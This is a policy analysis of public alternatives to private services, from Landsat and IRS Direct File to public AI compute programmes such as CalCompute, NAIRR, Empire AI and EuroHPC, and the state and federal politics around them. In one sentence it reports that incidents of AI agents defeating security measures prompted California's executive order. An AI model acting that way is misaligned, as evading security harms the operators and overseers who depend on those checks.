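Congress reversed course in the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*. The Act's findings state that full commercialisation "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future" and that uncertain funding had put the programme at risk. In his signing statement, Bush (1992) welcomed the continued supply of data for science and national security.

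The government launched the next successful satellite itself in 1999, and in 2008 it made the images free. It had sold about 25,000 images in its best year, while users downloaded more than two million in 2010. Private companies still sell more detailed images, which show objects less than a metre across, while most Landsat images show detail only down to 30 metres. The 1984 transfer failed mainly because too few private customers would pay the full cost of the satellites, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a public service threatens a profitable market.

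### Direct File

Tax preparation was already a profitable market when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered offering online filing. In a published agreement (IRS, 2002), a consortium of software companies promised free online filing for at least 60 per cent of taxpayers, and the agency promised in return that it "will not compete with the Consortium" in providing such a service. The companies thus obtained by contract the kind of limit on public competition that cable companies had to seek from legislatures.

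Few taxpayers used the programme, known as Free File, and journalists found that companies had steered eligible people towards paid products. In December 2019 the IRS dropped its promise not to compete with the companies, according to ProPublica's *IRS Reforms Free File Program, Drops Agreement Not to Compete With TurboTax*. A 2022 law funded a study of a public filing system. The IRS opened its own service, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024 and extended it to 25 in 2025.

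The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) announced the suspension of Direct File, citing low use and high cost. An audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), gives the number of people eligible to use it.

| 2025 filing season | Direct File | Free File |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible (estimate) | 32 million | 98 million |
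| Returns filed | 296,531 | About 2.7 million |
| Share of those eligible | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Direct cost to the government | At least $41 million | Little |

The Treasury's figure of $138 a return is accurate for a small, new service but is a poor guide to the cost of a larger one. TIGTA found that technology made up $12.7 million of the $16.2 million that the IRS recorded for Direct File from October 2024 to May 2025, and much of that cost would not have grown with the number of users. The service also did not get a fair test of demand, because news outlets wrongly reported its end in February 2025 and managers received orders to stop developing it in March. But 59 per cent of those who signed in that year did not file through it, and neither did most of those who signed in during 2024, before the political threat. Some discovered only after signing in that their state or type of income did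 not qualify.

The companies lobbied throughout. NOTUS reported that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, spent a record $3.7 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Sludge's *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit's Lobbying Surge* (2025) reported that it spent more than $1.2 million in the first three months of 2025, its largest quarter. These sums cover every issue on which Intuit lobbied. Fortune (2023) gave the same caution about a total of $39.3 million since 2006, which also included spending by supporters of free filing. In spring 2025 a House bill proposed to end Direct File, but the final law only funded a Treasury report on replacing it.

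Intuit's lobbying probably helped put Direct File on the Republican agenda, but the party had other reasons to oppose it. The National Taxpayers Union celebrated its end in *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing*. An administration hostile to the service had taken office, and the Treasury could stop it without a new law. In *Reviving Direct File*, Smith and Zucker (2026), who worked on the project, blame its slow start. Internal discussions began in 2021, but taxpayers could not use the service until 2024, so it had too few users to defend it a year later. The weather service, by contrast, had generations of users when Santorum introduced his bill.

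Direct File may yet return, because the IRS's *Direct File* code remains public, and in November Moynihan (2026) argued for reviving the service in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*. A month earlier, Intuit had announced free federal filing for returns of any complexity, with a $15 charge for state returns (Bramwell, 2026, *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*). The offer could be an investment meant to preempt a revived public service, but tax companies also cut prices to win customers from each other.

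### Research limits and lost sales

Companies sometimes fight a facility even when only researchers can use it. In 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which the NSF funds, chose a supercomputer from the Japanese company NEC for climate research. Cray, an American rival, complained that NEC was selling below cost. The Commerce Department set a duty of 454 per cent on NEC's machines, and the purchase fell through. Cray wanted the sale for itself and did not object to public supercomputing. Similarly, PSI and UUNET hoped to win the universities on the free backbone as customers.

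Companies may also welcome a public programme for ordinary consumers. Nextgov's *IRS makes online tax prep deal* (2002) reported that a computer industry association called Free File a victory in its campaign to stop agencies from "sliding into e-commerce". The programme aimed to serve tens of millions of households, but tax software companies supplied the software and the IRS agreed to stay out of their market.

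Companies' opposition to public facilities depends more on the sales they expect to lose than on whether the users are researchers. A research-only rule avoids conflict best when researchers could not otherwise afford the service and companies can sell equipment to the facility. This conclusion rests on a few well-known disputes. Companies that quietly accept a public facility leave little evidence of their reasons, and some may have thought it too small to fight.

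Users can also put pressure on the rule. In 1990 NSFNET's traffic was growing by 15 to 20 per cent a month, and commercial services regularly asked for access. The NSF chose to hand general traffic to private carriers and keep a smaller network for research. It could instead have opened a subsidised network to the commercial services and competed with the carriers, or kept refusing access while demand grew.

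## Public AI compute and public models in 2026

Most public AI compute in 2026 goes to researchers, who apply for time on a shared machine much as they have at the NSF's supercomputer centres since the 1980s. In the table, "running" means people can use the service now, and "planned" means no government has yet committed the money to build it.

| Programme | Legal basis | Owner and operator | Money | Users | Status |
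|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute (California) | SB 53, in a section not yet in force | Publicly owned, preferably within the University of California | None | Undecided | Planned |
| Community college AI network (California) | Budget request | The college system | $21 million requested | The colleges | Planned |
| Empire AI (New York) | 2024 state budget | A consortium of universities | More than $400 million, public and private | Researchers at member universities | Running |
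| NAIRR (United States) | The NSF's general powers | Agencies, universities and companies own the machines; the San Diego Supercomputer Center coordinates | $35 million over five years for operations | Researchers and teachers | Running |
| AI Factories (EU) | EU regulation | The EU and host countries | About €7 billion for all of EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Running and growing |
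| AI Research Resource (UK) | Government spending, with no law of its own | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge run the main machines | About £225 million for the Bristol machine | Researchers and small companies | Running |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cabinet decision, 2024 | Private data centres | About $1.25 billion for the whole mission | Researchers, students, start-ups | Running |

### CalCompute

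California has had a law about a public AI cluster for more than a year but has spent nothing on the cluster. The idea first appeared in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes how the bill's sponsors returned with SB 53, a much less controversial bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Most of the law deals with the safety practices of companies that train very large models.

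The section on CalCompute requires a consortium inside California's Government Operations Agency to write a plan for a computing cluster. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the consortium has fourteen unpaid members. The agency's secretary appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee appoints three from public interest groups. They must report on the computing capacity California already has, the cost of building and running CalCompute, possible sources of funding, who should govern it and who may use it. The consortium dissolves after it reports.

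The legislature has already settled some of CalCompute's design. It must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which rules out a scheme that only hands out vouchers for private clouds, and it must have staff to run the platform and help people use it. The consortium has to try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The university already runs supercomputers, and the state constitution gives its governing board considerable independence from the legislature. CalCompute would therefore start there with trained staff and an owner that outlasts any one project, as a broadband network run by a city electric utility does, but without the utility's steady income from customers.

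The CalCompute provisions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) become "operative only upon an appropriation", according to the bill's summary. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out when it reviewed its budget in May 2026. Without the money, the provisions have no legal force, so the official consortium doesn't exist and nobody has a legal duty to write the report.

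An independent group is writing it anyway. The UC CalCompute Coalition consists of University of California students, alumni and faculty, and its partners include TechEquity and the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against monopolies. According to its page *What Is CalCompute?*, the coalition had meant to suggest candidates for the fourteen seats and press the legislature for the money. Daniel Romo, who directs the resulting consortium, told StateScoop that after the budget decision "we had all the connections and network to form the consortium ourselves", and that the agency gave its blessing. The consortium's members include researchers from seven California universities and people from New York's Empire AI.

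The non-profit, also called CalCompute, asked for about $13,700 on a crowdfunding site for public-interest projects to help with the report: $10,000 to rent computing time and $3,700 for AI models to assist with research and writing. The total is less than the price of one high-end AI chip. The group planned to finish its study of costs in September, of governance in October and of the workforce in December, and to deliver the report on 1 January 2027, the date in the law. Its questions included how renting compares with owning and what would keep a public option accountable to the public.

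The legislature can still use the report, but it will carry less weight than the law intended because the Assembly speaker and the Senate did not choose the members, and labour organisations have no guaranteed seats. But a volunteer report costs the state nothing and keeps the idea under discussion until the next budget.

CalCompute gained a second, more official supporter on 16 November, when California's Government Operations Agency published a report on AI safety. The report resulted from Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September after a series of incidents in which AI agents defeated security measures. According to StateScoop, the report recommends a publicly owned and operated CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. To pay for it, the agency suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay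 to independent verification organisations, which check AI systems for safety.

A surcharge would give CalCompute income every year and make AI companies pay for it instead of general taxpayers. But the cluster's budget would then depend on a verification market that barely exists. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, sets up a framework for verification organisations, but requiring developers to use them is one of the November recommendations. Even with a mandate, the surcharge could raise little. If twenty developers each paid $5 million a year for verification (invented figures), a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $10 million a year, enough for a modest cluster.

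The cluster's political prospects now depend partly on the safety bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the four new measures listed first in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) do not include the cluster, so legislators could pass the main safety proposals without it.

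The safety purpose is also narrower than the original one in SB 53, which was wider access to computing and research that benefits the public. Romo supports the agency's proposal but told StateScoop that it "doesn't cover the larger need" people feel for some control over the technology. Computing power is only part of what a safety tester needs. A researcher could use a public cluster to study published models and develop testing methods, but companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so the researcher would still need a company's permission to examine its unreleased systems in depth.

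### Campus clusters and Empire AI

California's public colleges and universities may build AI infrastructure before the state does. The community colleges, the country's largest higher education system, want $21 million from the state next year for their own, more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The University of California is considering a similar project but has made no formal proposal, and California State University has had early conversations with both. All three still buy commercial AI products.

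The colleges' proposal is for a system at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", which a rough calculation suggests is possible. The colleges have about 2.1 million students, so $21 million comes to $10 a student. The University of California's previous contract for ChatGPT set a minimum of $10 per user per month, or $120 a year. The public system would cost the same per user if about one college student in twelve used it for a year. This comparison favors the colleges, though, because the $21 million is for development and may not cover the running costs if the service becomes popular, and because students may prefer the better-known product.

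New York has gone further. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the legislature funded it in that year's budget. The plan combined up to $275 million from the state with about $125 million from universities and private donors. The universities formed a consortium to own the computers, which are at the University at Buffalo, and the first was running before the end of 2024. Nagar and Eaves complained in 2025 that few details of the project were public.

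New York and California started with similar ideas, but New York had money and a group of universities that had each agreed to contribute, while California had only a careful list of questions. New York worked out much of the rest later. It also had a large private donor, the Simons Foundation, at the start, which made the state's share easier to justify. The New York universities now have machines, staff and researchers who would object to losing them, and California's cluster has none of these.

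### The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource

The NSF started the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued. It was due to expire in January 2026, and Government Executive (2026) reports that the NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure.

To do this, the agency hired an operator. It asked for proposals in September 2025, and a year later it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) lists the Operations Center's duties, which include running a single website for applications, training and supporting users, and coordinating the agencies, universities and companies that supply the resources. The pilot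 reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

The award pays for operations, management and coordination but not for computers or other infrastructure, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Federal laboratories lend time on their machines, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other services. Private contributions made up 73 per cent of the pilot's original $110 million. They probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because donors tend to value credits at their own list prices.

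Nagar and Eaves estimated in 2025 that NAIRR's total computing power equalled that of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Divided equally among 900 teams, that is five or six chips each, enough to adapt or test an existing model but not to train a large one. Nagar and Eaves consider the total too little for American researchers as a whole, let alone other public bodies.

In August 2026 the NSF announced another programme on the same pattern. It will spend $100 million on up to ten state and regional AI hubs, each a group of universities, local governments, donors and companies. The NSF calls its role "catalytic", meaning it will pay for coordination, specialist staff and teacher training while the partners pool the money for the computers. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to support participants.

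The federal government still buys some hardware for academics. In 2024 the NSF committed $457 million to a new computing facility at the Texas centre, which NAIRR users will be able to use. But a machine that large takes years to plan and build, and the newer AI programmes rely on what partners are willing to give.

Two bills would give NAIRR a basis in law. The House version, the CREATE AI Act, has 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, and a committee approved an amended text 29–0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced a companion bill in April, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

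Neither party seems to oppose NAIRR, but agreement has been easier because the House sponsors gave up new funding. MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act* (2025) reports that, under the bill as introduced, NAIRR would run on donations from federal agencies and industry. The bill would make it harder for a future president to close the programme, but companies could still shrink it by giving less.

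The NSF's budget is a larger risk. The administration asked Congress for about $4.0 billion for the agency in 2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion Congress provided for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before. The agency spends about $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure, according to AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). The White House describes AI for science as a national mission, so it might protect that part of the budget. But the supercomputer centres and the staff who support NAIRR's users also depend on the rest.

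### Europe, Britain and Asia

EuroHPC is the largest of the multinational programmes. Researchers use its supercomputers free of charge, and companies may do so if they publish their results. The AI Factories scheme gives existing and new machines a team that helps start-ups and researchers use them. Nagar and Eaves reported a goal of fifteen factories by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, which would triple the network's AI capacity. EuroHPC had selected nineteen factories by October 2025. The EU pays up to half the cost of a new machine and the host country pays the rest, so several governments would have to lose interest before the whole programme failed.

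The European Commission has also proposed "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, or some twenty times NAIRR's capacity by the estimate above. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for four or five. The plan has since grown, but it was still at the planning stage in late 2026. Private companies would invest in the gigafactories and run them with the EU as a partner, so they would be closer to subsidised commercial data centres than to a university cluster. They would mainly serve companies that want to train models.

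Britain's AI Research Resource shows how quickly a programme without its own law can shrink and grow. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. A smaller one, Dawn, is at Cambridge. In 2024 a new government withdrew £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the resource and paused the exascale machine planned for Edinburgh. Neither decision required companies to lobby for a ban or Parliament to pass a repeal. In 2025 the same government restored £750 million for the Edinburgh machine and promised to expand the research resource twentyfold by 2030.

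Private data centres supply most of the chips in India's programme, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of what approved researchers, students and start-ups are charged to use them. By late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs. China's approach is the most ambitious. According to Nagar and Eaves, its national computing network, begun in 2021, links data centres and supercomputers so that researchers and companies can buy computing much as they buy electricity, and Chinese cities have opened more than thirty AI computing centres. American export controls limit the chips those centres can install.

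### How a public body can run a model it did not train

A government can offer an AI model without creating one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download such an "open-weight" model and run it on their own GPUs with free software that answers many people's requests at once.

Running a model mainly requires memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so two chips can hold the model and four leave ample room for the text that users send. Storing each weight less precisely reduces the memory needed, with some loss of quality. One server with eight such chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Training a leading model can cost $80 million to $100 million, according to the coalition's *What Is CalCompute?*, which matches estimates for models from around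 2023.

A public body that runs the model itself can keep confidential data on its own machines, which matters for medical and student records. It also decides when the model changes, whereas a private company can alter or withdraw its product at any time. If a better open-weight model appears, the public body can switch to it. The CalCompute non-profit argues that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones.

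The public operator still depends on developers to publish new models. A developer may stop releasing weights or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The operator can train an open-weight model further but often can't find out what data the developer used. It must also deal with misuse, because people can undo a published model's safety training. The non-profit lists this among the problems it must study.

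Switzerland went further and trained its own model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips that Switzerland had bought for general scientific use. The training text covered more than a thousand languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. The developers published the weights, the code and a full account of the training data, whereas most companies keep their training data secret. At release, the larger version performed about as well as good open models from the previous year.

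Apertus is therefore a case of full public model provision, and it was affordable because the supercomputer already existed. Its weakness is that few people can run a published model themselves. Swisscom, the mostly state-owned telephone company, offers it to businesses. A non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility runs a free chat website for Apertus and other publicly funded models, mainly on computing time donated by partners, and hopes that governments will eventually fund it like other utilities. The Utility comes closer than any programme in the table to a public option that anyone can use, but it has no statutory basis, secure budget or government owner.

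In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays others to train models. According to the NSF, it is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to develop fully open models for biology, materials science and other fields. The public will be able to use the results freely, but the government will not own or run the models.

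### Public and private spending

All these sums are small beside private investment. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect more than $600 billion in combined capital spending that year, most of it on data centres and chips. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the NAIRR operator's $35 million, meant to last five years, in about half an hour, Empire AI's original $400 million in six hours, and EuroHPC's entire seven-year budget in about five days.

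A public programme can't match the private companies at the frontier with sums like these. But Microsoft's purchase of a million chips doesn't change the needs of a research group that requires only eight. The spending gap matters most for a government that intends to train leading models or serve the whole population, and less for one that wants its universities to be able to test a model or teach with it.

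### The case for public provision

Nagar and Eaves base their argument on public goods, such as scientific knowledge, which everyone can use without using them up. A university earns little from publishing a discovery, so it can't pay for computing from the proceeds as a company can. If research increasingly needs AI chips, society will get less research than it wants unless someone else pays. The argument is sound for universities and partly supports free services for non-profits. It does not show that the government should own the machines, since a grant to rent them would solve the same problem.

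Supporters of public ownership rely more on arguments about market power. The CalCompute coalition says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the cloud market and that AI start-ups depend on their goodwill. A public cluster would give some users another supplier. A second cable company can affect the prices everyone pays, but a cluster with a few thousand chips is too small to do that, so it would mainly benefit the people who get time on it.

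The argument from independence is stronger. A researcher who studies the harms of a company's model should not need that company's free credits. Public agencies that handle medical or school records have a similar interest in setting their own terms instead of accepting a supplier's. Both are reasons for public ownership on a modest scale, even if the private service is cheaper and better.

### Obsolescence, low use and subsidy

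**Obsolescence.** Fibre in the ground lasts for decades, but AI chips lose their value within a few years. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, a reasonable guess for AI chips, a state that spends $100 million on a cluster could buy the same capacity for $25 million five years later. Private owners lose value just as fast and build that loss into their rental prices, but governments are more likely to pay for a machine once and then leave it to age. The NSF's centres deal with this by competing for a new machine every few years. A yearly surcharge like the one proposed in California would suit a cluster better than a single large appropriation. Older chips remain useful for teaching and for running small models.

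Low use makes public compute expensive because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one. If a GPU, with its share of the building, power and staff, cost $15,000 a year, and a private cloud rented out the same chip for $3 an hour, the public owner would break even at 5,000 hours a year, or 57 per cent use. Each hour used would cost the owner $2.14 at 80 per cent use and $5.71 at 30 per cent. Research clusters usually have queues, and NSF cites more than 800 projects as proof of demand for NAIRR, although free computing would attract applicants at almost any quality. A public chatbot would have much more trouble keeping users, who can easily switch to a private product that is free or cheap. The IRS's Direct File reached fewer than 1 per cent of eligible taxpayers in 2025. A public body that is unsure of demand can rent first and buy once it has regular users, though SB 53 commits CalCompute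 to a platform the state owns.

Public money for AI compute soon reaches Nvidia or a large cloud company, which critics see as a subsidy to the firms whose power the programme should limit. Every public laboratory buys equipment from private suppliers, so the fair way to compare renting with owning is by what the public has left at the end. Five years of cloud credits leave it with the research, while five years of ownership also leave it with trained staff, a building with a power supply, and machines that can run any open-weight model. Renting still makes sense for short projects and uncertain demand. Donated credits cost the public least but leave it most exposed, because the donor can end them and a programme that relies on them is poorly placed to test the donor's products.

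## How companies, legislators and residents have responded to public AI compute

No state appears to have banned or restricted publicly owned AI compute. Chip and cloud companies have mostly helped supply it, while their lobbying and campaign spending on AI has focused on the regulation of private companies. Residents have opposed data centres, and their objections could apply to public sites too.

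### The search for a ban

The Local Solutions Support Center, an American group that opposes most preemption, tracks bills in all fifty states that would limit local governments. Its *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026) counted nearly 850 such bills. In late April, its list of AI bills, *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), had twelve entries from nine states. Most would limit local regulation of AI or protect private computing. The center does not describe any of the twelve as stopping a city from owning computers or running an AI service.

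ALEC published the 2002 model bill on municipal networks and would be a likely source of a state ban on government-owned computing, but none of the 74 model policies it approved at its 2026 annual meeting concerns the subject. A general web search also found no such ban.

These checks could miss some restrictions. The center tracks limits on local governments, so it would probably not list a law stopping a state university from building a cluster. General laws against government competition with private business, such as North Carolina's Umstead Act, could also restrict a public AI service without mentioning AI. Legislators have also had little to ban, because most public compute serves researchers and no city is known to sell AI services to households. Missouri banned municipal telecommunications in 1997, eight years after the first municipal network opened.

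Three bills on foreign AI, one in Georgia and two in Florida, come closest to restricting public model provision. According to the center, they would forbid local governments to engage in any way with an AI system that a foreign entity owns or controls. Both Florida bills have failed. The sponsors are targeting foreign influence, but many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a rule like this could also stop a city from running those models on its own servers. That would depend on whether a court thought the developer still "controlled" a model the city had downloaded.

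### Suppliers and donors

Companies have been most supportive of federal research programmes such as NAIRR and the National Science Foundation's new AI hubs, for much the same reasons that computer makers supported the supercomputer centres. Cloud companies that donate credits also introduce researchers to their products.

Their views on California's cluster are less clear. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European ones. Both statements concerned the bill's safety rules, so neither is good evidence of the company's view of CalCompute. The CalCompute section also had no effect without an appropriation, so a company that disliked it had little reason to object.

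The known supporters of CalCompute are mostly students, academics and advocacy groups. Besides the groups already described, *What Is CalCompute?* lists as partners Secure AI and Encode, which work on AI safety and technology policy. It lists no cloud or AI companies as partners, and it criticises Microsoft for giving OpenAI preferential access to computing and Amazon for doing the same for Anthropic.

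Accounts of NAIRR's progress in Congress and of CalCompute's missing budget name no company that opposed either project, but quiet opposition could have gone unreported. Lobbying filings would only partly settle this. Colorado's filings show whether a client supports, opposes or merely monitors a bill, so the cable industry's neutrality in 2023 is well documented. Federal and Californian filings identify the bills or issues a company lobbied on but need not state its position. A filing that named SB 53 would not show whether the company cared about CalCompute, the bill's safety rules or both.

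| Group | Action | Position on public compute |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Nvidia | Donate services to NAIRR | Support, as suppliers |
| AMD, Dell, Intel | Intend to support the federal AI hubs | Support, as suppliers |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 and sells Claude to California at a discount | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Sought changes to SB 53's safety requirements | Unclear |
| ALEC | Promotes a right to private computing | No model policy against it in 2026 |

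### California's half-price contract

In June 2026, a month after leaving CalCompute out of its budget review, California agreed to buy Claude from Anthropic at half price. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), the discount applies to each user's subscription and comes with free training and technical help. Cities and counties get the same offer. The motor vehicles department already uses Claude in customer service, and the health care department uses it internally in its Medicaid programme.

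The two decisions are not direct alternatives, because the contract serves government employees, while supporters want CalCompute to serve researchers, non-profits and community groups. Agencies also pay for Claude as they use it, but the cluster needed an appropriation before it could begin. There is no evidence that Anthropic offered the discount to discourage a public competitor, and software companies often cut prices to win large customers.

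Even so, a discount makes a public alternative harder to justify. Suppose a state could run its own assistant on an open-weight model for $1.2 million a year, and a private one costs $30 per user per month (invented figures). The public assistant would be cheaper with more than about 3,300 users. If the private company halved its price, that threshold would rise to about 6,700. Free training has a similar effect, because employees used to one product will be reluctant to change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* reported a prediction that many departments would switch to the new contract.

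California has kept some independence by building its own interface, an assistant called Poppy. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) describes a state-managed platform that gives employees access to several companies' models. More than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments used the pilot, and Poppy became available across the state government on 1 July, two days after the Claude announcement. The state can replace one supplier's model with another's without moving its employees to a new system, which gives it bargaining power over each supplier. It still rents the models, so it depends on the suppliers as a group.

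The Claude agreement differs from the Free File agreement of 2002, in which the IRS promised not to compete with tax software companies. The governor's announcement does not commit California to such a promise. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended a publicly owned CalCompute, so the contract has evidently not ended official interest in one.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. Its sponsor, Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a government may restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computers only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government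 interest".

Courts usually reserve that test for restrictions on fundamental rights such as free speech. An ordinary business regulation normally needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. Under Montana's law, a company that objects to a county's limit on its data centre could ask the county to prove that no milder rule would work. The law lists some compelling interests, including preventing fraud and stopping nuisances that data centres cause.

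The law does not mention public ownership. A city that buys its own servers does not restrict anyone else's ability to own or use computers. A private company might lose customers to the city, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *Alabama Power Co. v. Ickes*, holding that a power company had no right to be free from lawful competition. A researcher denied access to a public cluster might argue that its access rules restrict the use of computing. That claim also looks weak, because the law protects private ownership and use and does not entitle anyone to time on a public machine.

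The wording may instead put public sites at a disadvantage. If a county pauses all new data centres, a private developer could challenge the pause under the Montana law, but a public body might not be able to, because the law refers to citizens' rights and private ownership. No court has settled that question, and a public university may have other legal protection from county rules.

ALEC probably adapted its *Right to Compute Act* from Montana's nearly identical bill, although critics often present the Montana law as the copy. Montana's law requires the operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls to write a "risk management policy", and it lists enforcing that duty among the compelling interests. ALEC's model lists the same interest but omits the duty itself. Montana's legislators had also amended this part of the bill, which first required "shutdown capabilities", and ALEC's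 model uses the amended wording. ALEC's broadband model similarly seems to have drawn on Utah's bill.

Other states have since considered right-to-compute laws. The Local Solutions Support Center counted five such bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, and Gizmodo reports in *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* that an Idaho bill failed in committee. ALEC Action argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that citizens should not have to persuade an agency that a technology is lawful. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, records its support for Montana's act in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026). Critics reply that such laws mainly protect large companies from local regulation. Both sides are arguing about how governments may regulate private computing, whereas the municipal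 broadband laws dealt with what governments may do themselves.

### Washington and state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* (2026) says it would have prevented local limits on AI data centres. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported another attempt in November 2025.

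President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with listed laws would lose access to BEAD money left over from building networks.

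The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws. That draft could not propose overriding lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms, or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits or the conditions on grants.

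Public compute is still a poor target for the lawsuits. The order directs the task force to look for state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations, but a state that buys chips and lends them to researchers is not regulating anyone. The Supreme Court has also held that a state has more freedom as a buyer or seller than as a regulator. In *Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980), it let South Dakota's state-owned cement plant favour local customers during a shortage. A state-owned cluster could probably favour local universities on the same reasoning.

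The grant conditions are a greater risk. Besides the BEAD money, the order told agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce AI laws that conflict with its policy. If the National Science Foundation applied such a condition to its AI hubs, universities in a state with an AI safety law could lose federal support for computing. California is at risk because the law that created CalCompute also regulates AI developers.

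The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list of onerous laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported in March that NTIA's guidance on $21 billion of BEAD money was also late. In June, NTIA's head promised the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). NTIA opened unused money to new construction projects in September, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). But at the end of that month, senators from both parties were still asking how states could spend the rest. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) lists six of the senators.

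Even without a list, the threat seems to have worked. MultiState reports that it helped persuade Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that it also shifted states' legislation towards child safety and data centres, which the order had exempted. BEAD money, which had earlier encouraged Colorado to give its cities more freedom over broadband, was now discouraging states from regulating AI.

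Congress could do more than the president. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which began as a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the bill itself would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would not affect state procurement.

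The auditing provision could still affect CalCompute indirectly. The surcharge proposed to fund the cluster would raise little unless California required developers to use independent verifiers, and a federal bar on new auditing rules could block that requirement. Trahan's alternative, proposed in November, would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would give California's requirement a better chance.

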